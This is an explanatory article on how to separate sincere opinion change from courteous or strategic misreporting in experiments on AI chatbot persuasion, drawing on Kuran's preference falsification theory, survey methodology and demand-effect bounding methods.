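# Separating expressed from private attitude change in evaluations of AI persuasion

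## What a persuasion study records and what a changed answer can mean

AI persuasion research uses experiments to measure how far a conversation with an AI system can change people's opinions or behaviour. Most of it concerns chatbots built on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, and nearly all of it dates from the past few years. Experimenters have reported that chatbots shifted voters' preferences, talked people into or out of conspiracy theories, and raised money for charity. Governments and AI companies follow the results because a persuasive model could serve a political campaign or a fraudster as easily as a health service.

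Most of these findings rest on comparing two survey answers. *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) describes ratings before and after the conversation as the field's most common method. If the second answer is closer to the chatbot's position, the researcher concludes that the conversation persuaded the participant. That conclusion is often right, but people also adjust their answers to suit whoever is asking or to make a certain impression. Because an adjusted answer looks the same on a rating scale as a sincere one, anyone who designs or judges such a study needs a way to distinguish them.

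### The standard design

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran one of the largest experiments of this type. Participants first answered three questions about their agreement with one of ten stances on UK policy, and the mean of their answers gave a score from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigned each participant to a text conversation with an AI system arguing for the stance, a text conversation with a human arguing for it, or a control chat with ChatGPT-4o about a non-political subject. The persuasive conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes and six turns, where a turn is one message from the participant and one reply. Afterwards, participants answered the same three questions again.

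The study includes a control chat because people's ratings can change between the two askings even without persuasion. Some people reread the question, some move back from an extreme first answer, and all of them have had fifteen minutes to think. Control participants' ratings change for the same reasons, so the researchers can subtract that change. The remainder is the treatment effect, the average difference in an outcome between people randomly assigned to persuasion and people assigned to a control conversation. *DeliberationBench* (2026), which tests how ordinary policy discussions with AI models change people's views, has the same structure, with a control chat about travel.

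Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the effect with a regression, a statistical model that predicts the second rating from the first rating, the issue, the assigned group and the number of conversations the participant had already held. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, and including the first rating makes the estimate more precise by accounting for much of the remaining variation between people. The model also accounts for the fact that some persuaders are better than others and that the same participant can appear more than once.

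The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight paid hours to research them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points above the control chat | Further points by which AI exceeded them |
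|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople (132) | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Laypeople selected through a persuasion tournament (87) | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers (19) | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters (56) | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching (43) | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Adding across either the laypeople's row or the debaters' row puts the AI systems about 13 points above the control chat. Among participants who began by opposing their assigned stance, 48% ended up supporting it after talking to AI, against 24–34% for the various groups of humans. The advantage seems to come from volume. When the researchers held the AI systems to messages of human length, sent at human speed, the systems did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation closely tracked how far it moved people's ratings. (A further study in the same paper measured donations.)

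If people were weighing information, the effect should grow with the number of claims. But such growth does not prove that they were, because a longer and denser case for one side also makes it clearer to participants which answer it favors.

### Expressed and private attitude

An expressed attitude is the opinion a person reports or shows to others, including in a survey. A private attitude is the opinion that guides the person's unobserved choices and that they would give if no one could link the answer to them. Misreporting is the gap between the two, whatever its cause. The term does not imply blame, since it covers people who give a slightly higher rating out of courtesy as well as people who lie.

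Both ratings in the standard design are expressed attitudes, but researchers sometimes interpret them as private ones. For instance, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) treats movement on a 0–100 self-report scale as a change in "internal belief".

By definition, each person's answer equals their private attitude plus their misreporting. The same holds for the average of a group, and therefore for the difference between two groups:

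effect on answers = effect on private attitude + effect on misreporting

Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose that after the conversations the two groups look like this:

| | Control chat | Persuasive chat | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average private attitude | 50 | 57 | 7 |
| Average misreporting | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Average answer | 52 | 63 | 11 |

The researcher sees only the bottom row and reports an effect of 11 points. Seven of those points come from people changing their minds, and four come from people changing how they report their views.

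Misreporting does not bias the difference between the groups if both misreport by the same amount on average, even if individuals vary widely. If both groups overstated their agreement by 20 points, the averages would be 70 and 77 instead of 50 and 57, and the difference would still be the true 7. This breaks down near the ends of the scale, since a person who has already inflated an answer to 100 has no room to show a further increase. Comparison with the control group also cannot remove misreporting caused by the conversation itself, because control participants heard no argument to be polite about. Subtracting the first rating cannot remove it either, because participants gave that rating before they met the chatbot.

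Random assignment establishes that the conversation caused the 11-point change, but not how much of it was a change in private attitudes and how much was a change only in what people reported. Private attitudes could have changed by 0 points, with reporting accounting for all 11. They could also have changed by 14, with people admitting to 3 points less than that. The researcher can't work out both parts from their sum alone, and so needs another measurement or an assumption.

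Comparisons between persuaders are more reliable. Subtracting the debaters' effect from the AI systems' effect removes any misreporting that both kinds of conversation cause equally, so the 4.6-point advantage is more secure than the 13-point effect used to calculate it. The amount of misreporting may still differ between the two, however. Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell participants whether their partner was a person or a machine, but the AI systems' replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. Participants who inferred which one they were talking to may have been more or less inclined to feign agreement with a machine than with a person.

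### Why people misreport

A demand effect is a change in answers that occurs because participants guess what the researcher hopes to find. Participants in a persuasion study can guess this easily, because a chatbot argues for one side and they then answer the opening question again. In *How We Do Things with Surveys*, Neblo, Minozzi and Green (2025) distinguish two kinds of demand. Some participants may try to supply evidence for the researcher's hypothesis, though the authors accept earlier experimental work in which this kind of demand was generally minimal. Others may follow the ordinary norms of conversation and report how they think they ought to have reacted. This second kind is harder to dismiss in a persuasion study. After a conversation partner has spent 14 minutes giving reasons, repeating exactly the same number can feel like admitting that one didn't listen, and a participant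 who wants to seem open-minded will change their answer a little.

The wish to appear consistent has the opposite effect. Someone who answered 30 at the start and would now privately answer 45 may repeat 30, or say 35, to avoid looking easily led. Control participants have no such change to hide, so the study underestimates the chatbot's effect on private attitudes.

Social desirability bias is a shift towards answers that society approves of, whether or not the researcher wants them. A chatbot arguing for a respectable position may inflate the measured effect by reminding people which answer is respectable. If it argues for a disreputable position, people it has persuaded may not say so, which would make the effect look smaller. The economist Timur Kuran uses the term preference falsification for cases where perceived social pressure leads someone to express a preference other than their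 own.

Survey methodologists distinguish deliberate impression management from self-deception, in which people are unaware that they are flattering themselves. *Applying an extended theoretical framework for data collection mode*, a review of how the form of a survey affects its answers, cites evidence that impression management depends on whether answers are public or anonymous and that self-deception does not. Self-deception is therefore part of the private attitude on the definitions used here, because a person who sincerely believes something flattering about their own views would report it anonymously too.

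Deference to the chatbot can also mean two different things. Psychologists distinguish informational conformity, in which people go along with others because they assume the others are more likely to be right, from normative conformity, in which they do so to avoid friction or gain acceptance. *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024), an experiment in which people discussed issues with AI agents, has a questionnaire item for each. Participants reported whether they accepted the agents' opinion because it had persuaded them, and whether they accepted it although it had not. Only acceptance without persuasion is misreporting. Wardle and colleagues warn that measured effects may reflect deference to machine authority instead of critical evaluation. They may well be right, but a person who believes a claim because a computer made it does believe the claim, so their concern is about how the private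 attitude changed, which is a separate question.

It is uncertain whether people feel social pressure from a machine. In a classic experiment by Clifford Nass and colleagues, summarised in *Mobile Health Interventions*, people completed a tutoring task on a computer and then evaluated it. They gave higher marks when the same computer asked for the evaluation than when they answered on another computer or on paper, and afterwards they denied having been polite. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (2023; CASA stands for "computers are social actors") reports a direct replication that did not find the effect. The replicators suspect that the effect faded as people became familiar with computers. If they are right, the result does not settle how people treat newer and far more talkative machines. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) reviews work on robots and virtual characters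 and describes normative conformity as generally weaker with them than with humans, though it can grow as the machine becomes more human-like.

Expressive responding means giving an answer to make a point. Neblo and colleagues cite a study of the 2020 US election in which some Republicans said they had voted in person, although official records showed that they had voted by post, a method their party's leaders had attacked. Scholars disagree about why people give such answers. One explanation is "cheerleading", in which people know the true answer but deliberately give the partisan one, which is misreporting. Another is "congenial inference", in which people work out a sincere answer on the spot while party loyalty happens to be on their mind. This is not misreporting, provided that they would reach the same answer when nobody could trace it to them.

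In a chatbot study, participants may use their answers to make a point to the chatbot. Wardle and colleagues examined transcripts from a 2024 experiment in which a chatbot tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories. One participant said, "I'm sick of talking to a pile of wires and electrical impulses." If someone this frustrated moves their rating away from the chatbot's position, they could be protesting, or their conviction could have hardened. Experiments by Velez and Liu, which Neblo and colleagues also discuss, suggest that people dig in when a counterargument is rude but not when it is polite.

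Some of these motives push answers towards the chatbot's position and others push them away, so correcting for misreporting might not shrink a reported effect.

### The objection from constructed attitudes

All of this assumes that people have a private attitude from which their reported one can differ, which many public opinion researchers doubt. In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1992) looked at Americans who were asked the same questions twice in 1980, six months apart. On relations with Russia and the level of government services, only 45% to 55% gave the same answer both times, and about 30% would have done so by chance. The wording and order of questions can also change answers substantially. In a Cold War experiment they cite, 37% of respondents would let communist reporters into the United States, compared with 73% of those first asked whether American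 reporters should be allowed into Russia.

They explain this by arguing that most people have a mix of considerations, or reasons for favouring one side or the other, that do not add up to a position. When people are asked a question, they answer from whichever considerations come to mind first. One man in an interview study they draw on could not decide whether the government should guarantee incomes. He thought the rich were mostly undeserving and was also angry at people who would not work. He had no fixed opinion that a better question could have uncovered, because his answer depended on which of these he was thinking about.

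Schwarz (2007), in *Attitude Construction*, goes further and accounts for the main findings about attitudes without assuming any enduring disposition. Fazio (2007), in *Attitudes as Object-Evaluation Associations of Varying Strength*, holds that at least some attitudes are stored in memory as links between a thing and an evaluation of it, and come to mind automatically when a person encounters the thing. The links vary in strength, so the two views need not conflict on every issue. Zaller and Feldman expect steadier answers on matters close to daily life. Researchers should expect the most construction in stances on matters such as an obscure regulation.

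If people construct their attitudes when asked, the definition of a private attitude needs only a small adjustment, because it doesn't require a stored attitude. A private attitude is then the answer a person would construct if no one could link it to them. Asked repeatedly under those conditions, the person would give a spread of answers around a centre, which matches Zaller and Feldman's description of most opinions as having "both a central tendency and a variance". Persuasion then means a change in the mix of considerations behind those answers. The randomised comparison can still detect this change, since chance variation in what comes to mind affects both groups alike and makes the estimate noisier without biasing it.

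A person's private attitude varies with time and setting. In the standard design, participants give their second rating minutes after a conversation full of arguments for one side. A sincere answer at that moment will lean towards that side, and may shift back once the arguments are no longer fresh in mind. A conversation can therefore really change private attitudes, with no misreporting, and the change can be gone in a month.

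This makes a follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues harder to interpret. They re-surveyed 2,782 participants five to ten months after the conversations. The AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The researchers argue that effects lasting for months are hard to reconcile with people "saying what they thought researchers wanted to hear". That is a reasonable argument about the remaining 1.9 points, though participants were answering the same research team's questions again. But it has little bearing on the 11 points that disappeared. Participants could have misreported their attitudes only during the original study, or they could have answered honestly based on arguments they later forgot.

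Neblo and colleagues raise a different objection, that researchers are wrong to treat the expressed attitude as a faulty copy of the private one. They argue that answering a survey is an act in itself, which people use to show loyalty or uphold a norm. They side with critics who ask why a concealed belief should drive behaviour more than the commitment that led the person to conceal it. This argument is persuasive for some purposes. Researchers worried that chatbots will change what people are willing to say in public should measure the expressed attitude, and misreporting is part of the effect they are studying, but those worried about a secret ballot need to measure the private attitude. Researchers have to decide which of these a study is about before they can say whether four points of misreporting are an error.

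### What studies have counted as persuasion

Published work has not settled this consistently. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled experiments that compared messages or conversations from language models with human ones. Seven studies with 17,422 participants met their criteria and yielded 12 separate results. The outcomes were these:

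| Outcome | Results | What the researchers recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude change | 4 | Ratings of political positions after a conversation |
| Policy support | 3 | Ratings of a policy after reading a message |
| Perceived message effectiveness | 2 | Ratings of pro-vaccination messages |
| Scaled agreement | 1 | Agreement with the claims of propaganda |
| Behavioural intention | 1 | What participants said they would do |
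| Compliance rate | 1 | Whether quiz takers chose the answer the persuader urged |

These outcomes measure different things. A person can rate a vaccination message as effective without changing their own view of vaccines, so the rating need not reflect a change in either expressed or private attitude. Hölbling and colleagues note that such ratings may overstate persuasion because of social desirability, and when a study offered several measures, they preferred those closer to behaviour. The quiz result records an actual choice, but about a question of fact.

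The meta-analysis converted each result into Hedges' g, the difference between two groups in standard deviations (SD, a measure of how widely answers are spread), with a correction for small samples. The pooled difference between language models and humans was 0.02 SD, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. This result describes older systems, since the search for studies ended in May 2025 and the models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7. The later experiment with expert persuaders is now a better guide to what current models can do. Converting the results to SDs puts them on a common scale, but a g computed from message ratings still measures only a difference in message ratings.

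About three-quarters of the variation among the 12 results was due to something other than chance. The authors tested whether the model, the conversation format or the subject matter explained it. They did not test the type of outcome, so it is unknown how much of the disagreement arose because studies measured different things under the same name.

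## Working out whom a participant may be trying to please

Misreporting can inflate or shrink a measured effect, so a researcher needs a way to predict which it will do on a given issue. Timur Kuran's theory of preference falsification helps because it treats stating an opinion as a choice with benefits and drawbacks. Kuran introduced the theory in a 1987 article, "Chameleon Voters and Public Choice", and extended it in his book *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). Both contrast a private preference, which a person would express in a secret ballot, with a public preference, which the person conveys to others.

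### How people choose what to say

In Kuran's account, a person weighs three kinds of utility, the economist's term for how much someone values a result. Intrinsic utility comes from the outcome itself, such as the policy a country ends up with. Reputational utility comes from how other people treat someone known to hold a view. Expressive utility comes from saying what one thinks, so people lose something by hiding a view even when nobody finds out. *Quick Take*, a newsletter post on the theory, quotes the 1987 article's claim that people "derive utility from the act of expressing their preferences".

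*Review of Timur Kuran, Private Truths, Public Lies* (Rasmusen, 1996) gives the example of someone who privately favours 30 on a scale from 0 to 100 but would get the best response from others by declaring 70. This person will say 30 if they care little about their reputation and 70 if they care about almost nothing else, but will more likely choose a number in between.

Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, puts the choice into symbols. With *x* for the private preference and *y* for the public one, both between 0 and 1, the person picks the *y* that maximises

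V(y) = R(y) + N(1 − |x − y|)

R is reputational utility. N is the utility of integrity, which falls as the public preference moves away from the private one. Intrinsic utility is missing because one person in a large society can't change the outcome and so has no reason to consider it. The same is true of most surveys, where one answer among thousands barely affects the average. Rasmusen objects that people do try to influence decisions and sometimes exaggerate to do so. A participant who expects a government to read the results might answer 100 to pull the average up, without trying to please anybody.

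### A simplified case

In the 1989 model people end up backing one of two parties, but a survey scale lets them shade an answer slightly. A simplified formula, which is not Kuran's own, describes this:

expressed view = private view + pressure weight × (expected answer − private view)

The expected answer is the one the participant thinks the audience wants. The weight is 0 for someone who ignores the audience and 1 for someone who says exactly what the audience wants to hear. (The formula follows if discomfort rises with the square of an answer's distance from the private view, displeasure rises with the square of its distance from the expected answer, and the person minimises a weighted sum of the two.)

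For example, a participant might privately hold a view of 30, think the expected answer is 60, and give that expectation a weight of 0.2. They would then answer 30 + 0.2 × (60 − 30) = 36. If they had no idea what anyone wanted before the conversation, their first answer was 30, so the study records six points of persuasion even though their private view has not changed.

The first row of this table shows that case, and the other two show what happens when the chatbot does change private views:

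| Case (weight 0.2 throughout) | Private view, before and after | Expected answer | Stated view, before and after | Measured change | Real change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No persuasion | 30, 30 | 60, after the conversation only | 30, 36 | 6 | 0 |
| Some persuasion | 30, 40 | 60, after the conversation only | 30, 44 | 14 | 10 |
| Persuasion to a stigmatised view | 30, 50 | 10, before and after | 26, 42 | 16 | 20 |

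In the second row, misreporting adds four points instead of six, because a person who has moved towards the expected answer has less left to fake. In the third row, the study understates persuasion, because people hide part of a disreputable view at both ratings and have more to hide after the chatbot has persuaded them. When the pressure is the same at both ratings, the reported change is smaller than the real change by a proportion equal to the weight, here a fifth, whichever direction the change takes.

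Some people have a negative weight. In a New Republic review of Kuran's *Private Truths, Public Lies*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein complains that Kuran pays too little attention to people who enjoy defying convention. With a weight of −0.1, the participant in the first row would answer 27.

Bursztyn and Fasnacht (2026) observed people concealing a stigmatised view in an experiment at the University of California, Berkeley, on whether transgender women should take part in women's sports. When votes were public, support for the stigmatised option fell and the abstention rate nearly doubled. Similarly, a participant in a persuasion study who has an embarrassing new opinion can quit the survey or choose the midpoint, and either will make the chatbot look less persuasive than it was.

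### Supporting stories and sudden shifts

People who falsify a preference often have to falsify knowledge as well, which Kuran defines as misrepresenting what one knows or understands under social pressure, usually to make a false preference convincing. If a participant raises a rating out of courtesy and is then asked why, the natural reply is to repeat the chatbot's arguments and call them strong. Researchers therefore shouldn't treat an explanation that matches the rating, or a high mark for the arguments, as independent evidence that the rating was sincere.

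Kuran's best-known application of the theory is to revolutions. In September 1977, 16 months before the Iranian monarchy fell, a CIA study judged the Shah's position very secure. Kuran's explanation is that people who disliked the government hid their dislike for as long as the opposition looked weak. Each person has a threshold, the level of visible opposition at which joining becomes worthwhile. In one of his examples, nobody opposes the government openly, and this is stable because nobody gains by going first. But if people come to expect that more than 20% will side with the opposition, those who dislike the government most switch sides. That makes switching safer for the next most hostile, and so on until everyone has publicly switched, without anyone's private preference needing to change.

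A chatbot that tells participants most people now hold a certain view could change which answer they think is acceptable without changing their own opinion. An evaluator who finds a large effect from such messages should suspect that participants changed only the answers they reported before concluding that they changed their minds.

Expressed and private attitudes can merge over longer periods. Sunstein's review describes Kuran's argument that people may adjust their private beliefs to match public pressure, because holding a view that others find stupid or offensive is distressing. A participant who agreed out of politeness might come to believe what they said.

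### The audiences in a paid online study

Lomasky, in *Private Truths, Public Lies*, another review of the book, points out that people express different preferences to different listeners. Someone taking a paid survey at home has no visible listener but may have several in mind:

| Audience | What it could reward or punish | What the participant may think it wants |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Can approve the work or refuse payment, and may think well or badly of the participant | A result that supports the study's hypothesis |
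| Chatbot | Can praise, or keep arguing, but has no control over pay | Agreement with its side |
| Survey platform | Controls access to future paid studies | Careful, consistent work, whatever the opinion |
| Imagined peers | Would approve or disapprove if they knew | The respectable view in the participant's own circle |

Researchers and platforms have the most concrete power over participants. *More Isn't Always Better*, for instance, admitted only workers with an approval rate of at least 95% on the crowdsourcing site Lancers, so a few rejections could disqualify someone from later work. This gives participants a reason to look attentive, which is different from a reason to agree. It could strengthen their wish to seem consistent or to show that they listened.

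A chatbot can do very little to reward or punish a participant, and the conversation is usually over by the second rating. Any social pressure it exerts probably comes from habits of politeness. That pressure may also affect the conversation itself, if people argue less with an AI than they would with a person.

Participants may also agree with a chatbot because they trust it, which is informational conformity rather than misreporting. The psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished this from normative conformity in 1955, calling the two informational and normative influence. Rasmusen criticises Kuran's book for not fully fitting informational conformity into its three utilities. His example is a group in a Korean restaurant who let one diner choose the dishes because they trust that person's judgement.

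The evidence on whether AI systems exert normative pressure is mixed. *More Isn't Always Better* describes such pressure as generally weaker from robots than from humans. It also reports that informational conformity to robots grows on uncertain tasks, such as judging someone's emotions. In other experiments it covers, groups of AI personas that shared a participant's identity made people more willing to donate.

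Its own experiment asked 348 people to predict strangers' incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, and whether speed daters would want to meet again. Participants made a prediction, read advice from one, three or five AI advisers, and then decided. Each adviser was right 70% of the time. People relied on the advice too much when the advisers largely agreed, and a single dissenter reduced the pressure to conform. Making the advisers seem more human did not increase conformity on average. It probably would have if participants had been trying to please the advisers, so the result fits informational influence somewhat better. But these tasks had correct answers, which most political questions lack. In an ordinary one-to-one political chat, the researcher seems a more likely source of normative pressure than the chatbot.

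### When belief and public speech diverge

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing these ideas in AI persuasion. Across four studies, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then rated their belief in it from 0 to 100 before and after talking with a chatbot that argued for or against it.

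In the first study, a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed raised belief in the theory by 13.6 points when arguing for it and lowered belief by 12.1 when arguing against it. The standard GPT-4o had similar effects in the second study, with changes of 11.9 and 12.9 points. In the third study, the researchers told the model to use only accurate arguments. The effect of promoting a theory fell to 4.6 points, partly because the model now sometimes argued against the theory it was supposed to promote. Debunking still lowered belief by 11.0 points.

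The fourth study, with 1,272 participants, also measured what people would say in public. Before and after the conversation, participants wrote an imaginary social media post about the theory and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to share it. Five AI models scored each post's stance without information about what the participant's chatbot had argued. A post counted as public support for the theory if its stance was favourable and the participant rated their likelihood of sharing it above 50.

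Debunking had a large effect on this measure. The share of participants who would post in favour of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2. Promotion did much less, even with the three models that usually followed the instruction to promote:

| Model | Rise in belief after promotion (points) | Fall in belief after debunking (points) | Rise in share who would post in favour, after promotion (percentage points) |
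|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 8.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 4.1 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 8.5 |

None of the rises in the last column is statistically significant at the 5% level, although those for Claude and Grok come close. The fourth model, GPT-5.2, mostly refused to promote the theories or argued against them. Participants assigned to hear it promote a theory believed the theory 14 points less afterward.

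Costello and colleagues describe this as a gap between private belief and public statements. The belief rating is an expressed attitude too, but participants writing the post also imagine their peers reading it. An obvious reading, based on Kuran's theory, is that people whom the chatbot had persuaded kept quiet to protect their reputations.

### Other explanations of the gap

GPT-5.2's refusals account for much of the gap. In the full sample, debunking shifted posts 28 times as much as promotion did, but in conversations where the model followed its instructions, it shifted them about three times as much. Refusals can't explain the rest, because debunking still shifted posts more even with models whose promotion changed belief at least as much as their debunking did.

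Debunking also produced more very large changes in belief. In the first study, it moved 16% of participants by 40 points or more, compared with 7% for promotion, and the fourth study showed the same pattern. People who have abandoned a theory may be more willing to write about it than people who have become slightly more inclined to believe it. But the gap was just as wide among participants whose belief had not moved towards the chatbot's side. This comparison is weaker than it looks because it selects people by how they responded to the conversation, so the two groups are no longer random.

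Caution about accuracy is harder to rule out. A person who privately thinks a theory 70% likely may hesitate to assert it in public because they could be wrong, regardless of what others would think of them. Costello and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind, but also cite evidence that sharing falsehoods damages a person's reputation. The study did not test whether participants would post under a pseudonym, which could help separate the two motives. A pseudonym should make someone protecting their reputation willing to post, while someone worried about spreading a falsehood should still hold back.

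The reputational explanation also has a difficulty. The share of people willing to post in favour fell by 23.9 points, so at least that share must have been willing at the start, when they were merely unsure, and evidently not everyone found conspiracy theories embarrassing. In the simplified formula, steady disapproval from peers also shrinks movement in both directions by the same fraction, so it cannot produce a gap by itself. Kuran's thresholds can produce one if the people who did not mind posting were already doing so and only reluctant people were left for promotion to persuade, which is plausible but untested.

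The study also has no control group, because earlier experiments of this type found almost no change in belief among people who talked with an AI about something else. But those experiments don't show what happens when people write a second post. If everyone became less willing to post in favour of their theory the second time, promotion would look weaker than it was and debunking would look stronger. A general drop of seven or eight points would be enough to make two equally large effects appear as a rise of 8.8 and a fall of 23.9.

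Costello and colleagues argue that demand effects cannot explain the gap, since participants had the same reason to please the researchers on both measures. This assumes that pleasing them was equally easy on both. Moving a slider takes a second and commits participants to nothing, whereas writing a post in favour of chemtrails, the poison trails that aircraft supposedly leave, takes more time and commitment. If some of the rise in belief after promotion was courtesy, we would expect a large change on the slider and a small one in the posts. The same courtesy would be easier after debunking, because participants would only have to write something respectable.

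The final rating was the most open to misreporting. Before giving it, everyone who had been assigned to hear the AI promote a theory was, for ethical reasons, told that the AI might have used false information. They confirmed that they understood, then talked with a second chatbot that corrected the false claims. In the first study, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. One participant's belief in chemtrails rose from 49 to 99 after the persuasion and fell to 10 after the correction. By then the researchers had made it clear which answer was the sensible one, so part of the reversal may reflect a wish to please them, though the correction may well have worked that thoroughly.

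### Does the theory apply to anonymous surveys?

The main objection to this argument is that Kuran's theory concerns public settings. He defines a private preference as what a person would express in a secret ballot, and anonymous surveys are a standard way to measure it. Econlib, an economics website, describes a study in which researchers confidentially interviewed 1,452 students at two American universities, and 88% said they had at some point pretended to hold more progressive views than they did. That figure is informative only if confidentiality freed the students from the pressure to pretend. If an online survey also removes that pressure, the pressure weight is zero and the expressed attitude is the private one.

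The objection is right about the more dramatic parts of Kuran's theory. Participants don't lose jobs or friends over a slider rating, and they can't set off a cascade if they never see one another's answers. The theory also gives no reason to expect much misreporting when the issue is uncontroversial and anonymity is good.

Anonymity does not rule out misreporting, for three reasons. First, participants have to believe they are anonymous, and they may doubt it when the platform that pays them has an account in their name. Second, people can feel social pressure without a real audience, because they keep their manners and their sense of what is shameful when they are alone. Survey researchers use list experiments, which hide each person's answer even from the researcher, because they suspect that ordinary anonymity is not always enough. Third, people misreport for reasons other than social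 pressure. Lomasky mentions the wish to amuse, or to be thought bold and unconventional, and neither requires the threat of punishment.

The theory can therefore say which way answers are likely to bend, while the size of the weight remains something to measure.

### Predicting the direction and size of misreporting

A researcher can make the prediction before collecting any data:

1. **Find out which answer each audience seems to want.** The research team knows the hypothesis and will guess badly. It is better to show the materials to a few dozen people from the same participant pool and ask which answer they think the researchers hope for, which answer most people they know would respect, and which answer they would be embarrassed to see made public.
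2. **Separate new pressures from standing ones.** A pressure that begins with the persuasive conversation inflates the measured effect if it points towards the chatbot's side and reduces it if it points away. A pressure that applies equally at both ratings and in both groups mostly shrinks the effect.
3. **Choose a range for each weight.** Consider whether the audience will see the answer, whether it can tell who gave it, and what it could do about it. For an anonymous rating on a mild issue, 0 to 0.1 is a reasonable starting assumption. A sensitive issue or a public statement calls for a range that reaches 0.2 or higher. A demand treatment, which tells participants outright which answer the researcher wants, can later replace some of this guesswork with a measurement.
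4. **Calculate the result at both ends of the range.** Do this once assuming no private change and once assuming a plausible one, adding a separate pull for each audience.
5. **Ask who might avoid answering.** If one side of the issue is embarrassing, compare how many people drop out or choose the midpoint in each group.
6. **Write the prediction down before the study begins**, including what result would count against it.

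Suppose, using Costello and colleagues' belief ratings as an example with invented weights, that participants privately start at 55 and the chatbot moves their private belief 10 points in the direction it argues. The chatbot's side also adds a pressure on their answers, towards 100 when it promotes a conspiracy theory and towards 0 when it debunks one, with a weight of 0.1. The poor reputation of conspiracy theories is a standing pressure towards 0, also with a weight of 0.1. Participants would answer 49.5 before the conversation, 62 after promotion and 36 after debunking. The study would therefore report a rise of 12.5 points and a fall of 13.5, when the true change in both cases was 10. On these assumptions the ratings overstate persuasion in both directions, by up to about a third, and the stigma attached to the theories is too weak to make the ratings understate the effect of promotion.

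## Testing whether participants answer to suit the researcher

A demand treatment can measure how much participants change their answers to suit the researcher, whereas researchers can only guess how much most other audiences influence those answers. The method grew out of a long-standing concern in psychology about how far volunteers will go to help a study succeed.

### The good subject

Orne (1962), in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, describes an attempt to find a task so pointless that volunteers would refuse it. A colleague gave each volunteer some 2,000 sheets of random digits, with 224 additions on every sheet, took away their watch and left. People kept adding for hours, and the experimenter gave up after five and a half. The researchers then told volunteers to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces before starting the next. People still carried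 on for hours, and said afterwards that it must have been an endurance test or something similar. Each group had only three or four people, which is too few to measure compliance, so these trials only illustrate it.

Orne's explanation is that volunteers respect science and want the study to work. They try to be a "good subject", someone who works out what the researcher hopes to show and then helps to show it, often without realising. Orne called all the cues that reveal the hypothesis "demand characteristics", including recruitment notices, campus rumours and the experimenter's manner. The procedure can be a cue too. If researchers give the same test before and after a treatment, Orne writes, "even the dullest college student is aware that some change is expected".

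Orne also suspected that very obvious cues can backfire. Volunteers want the study to work but feel obliged to report honestly, so someone who becomes fully aware of the researcher's hopes may try to be fair by answering in the opposite direction. If that happens after a conversation with an openly persuasive chatbot, the study will understate the chatbot's effect.

The simplest check is to ask participants at the end what they thought the study was about. Orne warned that this often produces a "pact of ignorance", in which participants hide what they guessed because they suspect that knowing too much will disqualify them, and researchers don't press them because they don't want to throw away data. Even honest replies would be hard to interpret. A participant who followed the chatbot's arguments closely is more likely both to be persuaded and to guess the study's purpose, so a link between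 guessing and changing one's answer wouldn't necessarily come from a wish to please the researcher.

### Bending answers on purpose

De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, avoid this problem by randomising the pressure itself. They push some participants up and others down, on the reasoning that the answer people would give without any push should lie in between. In a persuasion study the method would work like this:

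1. Randomly assign participants to the persuasive chat or the control chat, as usual.
2. Before the final rating, randomly give some people in each group a positive demand treatment, which signals that the researchers want or expect a higher answer. Give others a negative one, which signals the opposite, and leave the rest without any instruction.
3. Calculate the average final rating in each of the six resulting cells.

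De Quidt and colleagues write a+ for the average answer under the positive instruction and a− for the average under the negative one. In the ordinary study, without an instruction, the average is aL, where L stands for the "latent" demand that the study's own cues already create. Finally, a is the average that people would give if they had no wish to please the researcher. The method needs two assumptions about these averages:

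- Monotonicity: a− ≤ aL ≤ a+. Asking for a higher answer does not lower the average, and asking for a lower one does not raise it.
- Bounding: a− ≤ a ≤ a+. The instructions are strong enough to overcome any demand that the study already creates.

Researchers can check monotonicity because they observe all three averages. They can't check bounding directly, because nobody observes a.

The effect that the researcher wants is a(treated) − a(control). It is smallest if the treated group's average is as low as the bounds allow and the control group's is as high as they allow, and it is largest in the opposite case:

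a−(treated) − a+(control) ≤ effect ≤ a+(treated) − a−(control)

Here is an invented example on a scale from 0 to 100:

| | Negative instruction | No instruction | Positive instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive chat | 58 | 62 | 65 |
| Control chat | 48 | 50 | 53 |

The ordinary comparison gives an effect of 62 − 50 = 12 points. The lower bound is 58 − 53 = 5 and the upper bound is 65 − 48 = 17. If the assumptions hold, a wish to please the researcher cannot explain the whole effect, because even the lower bound is above zero.

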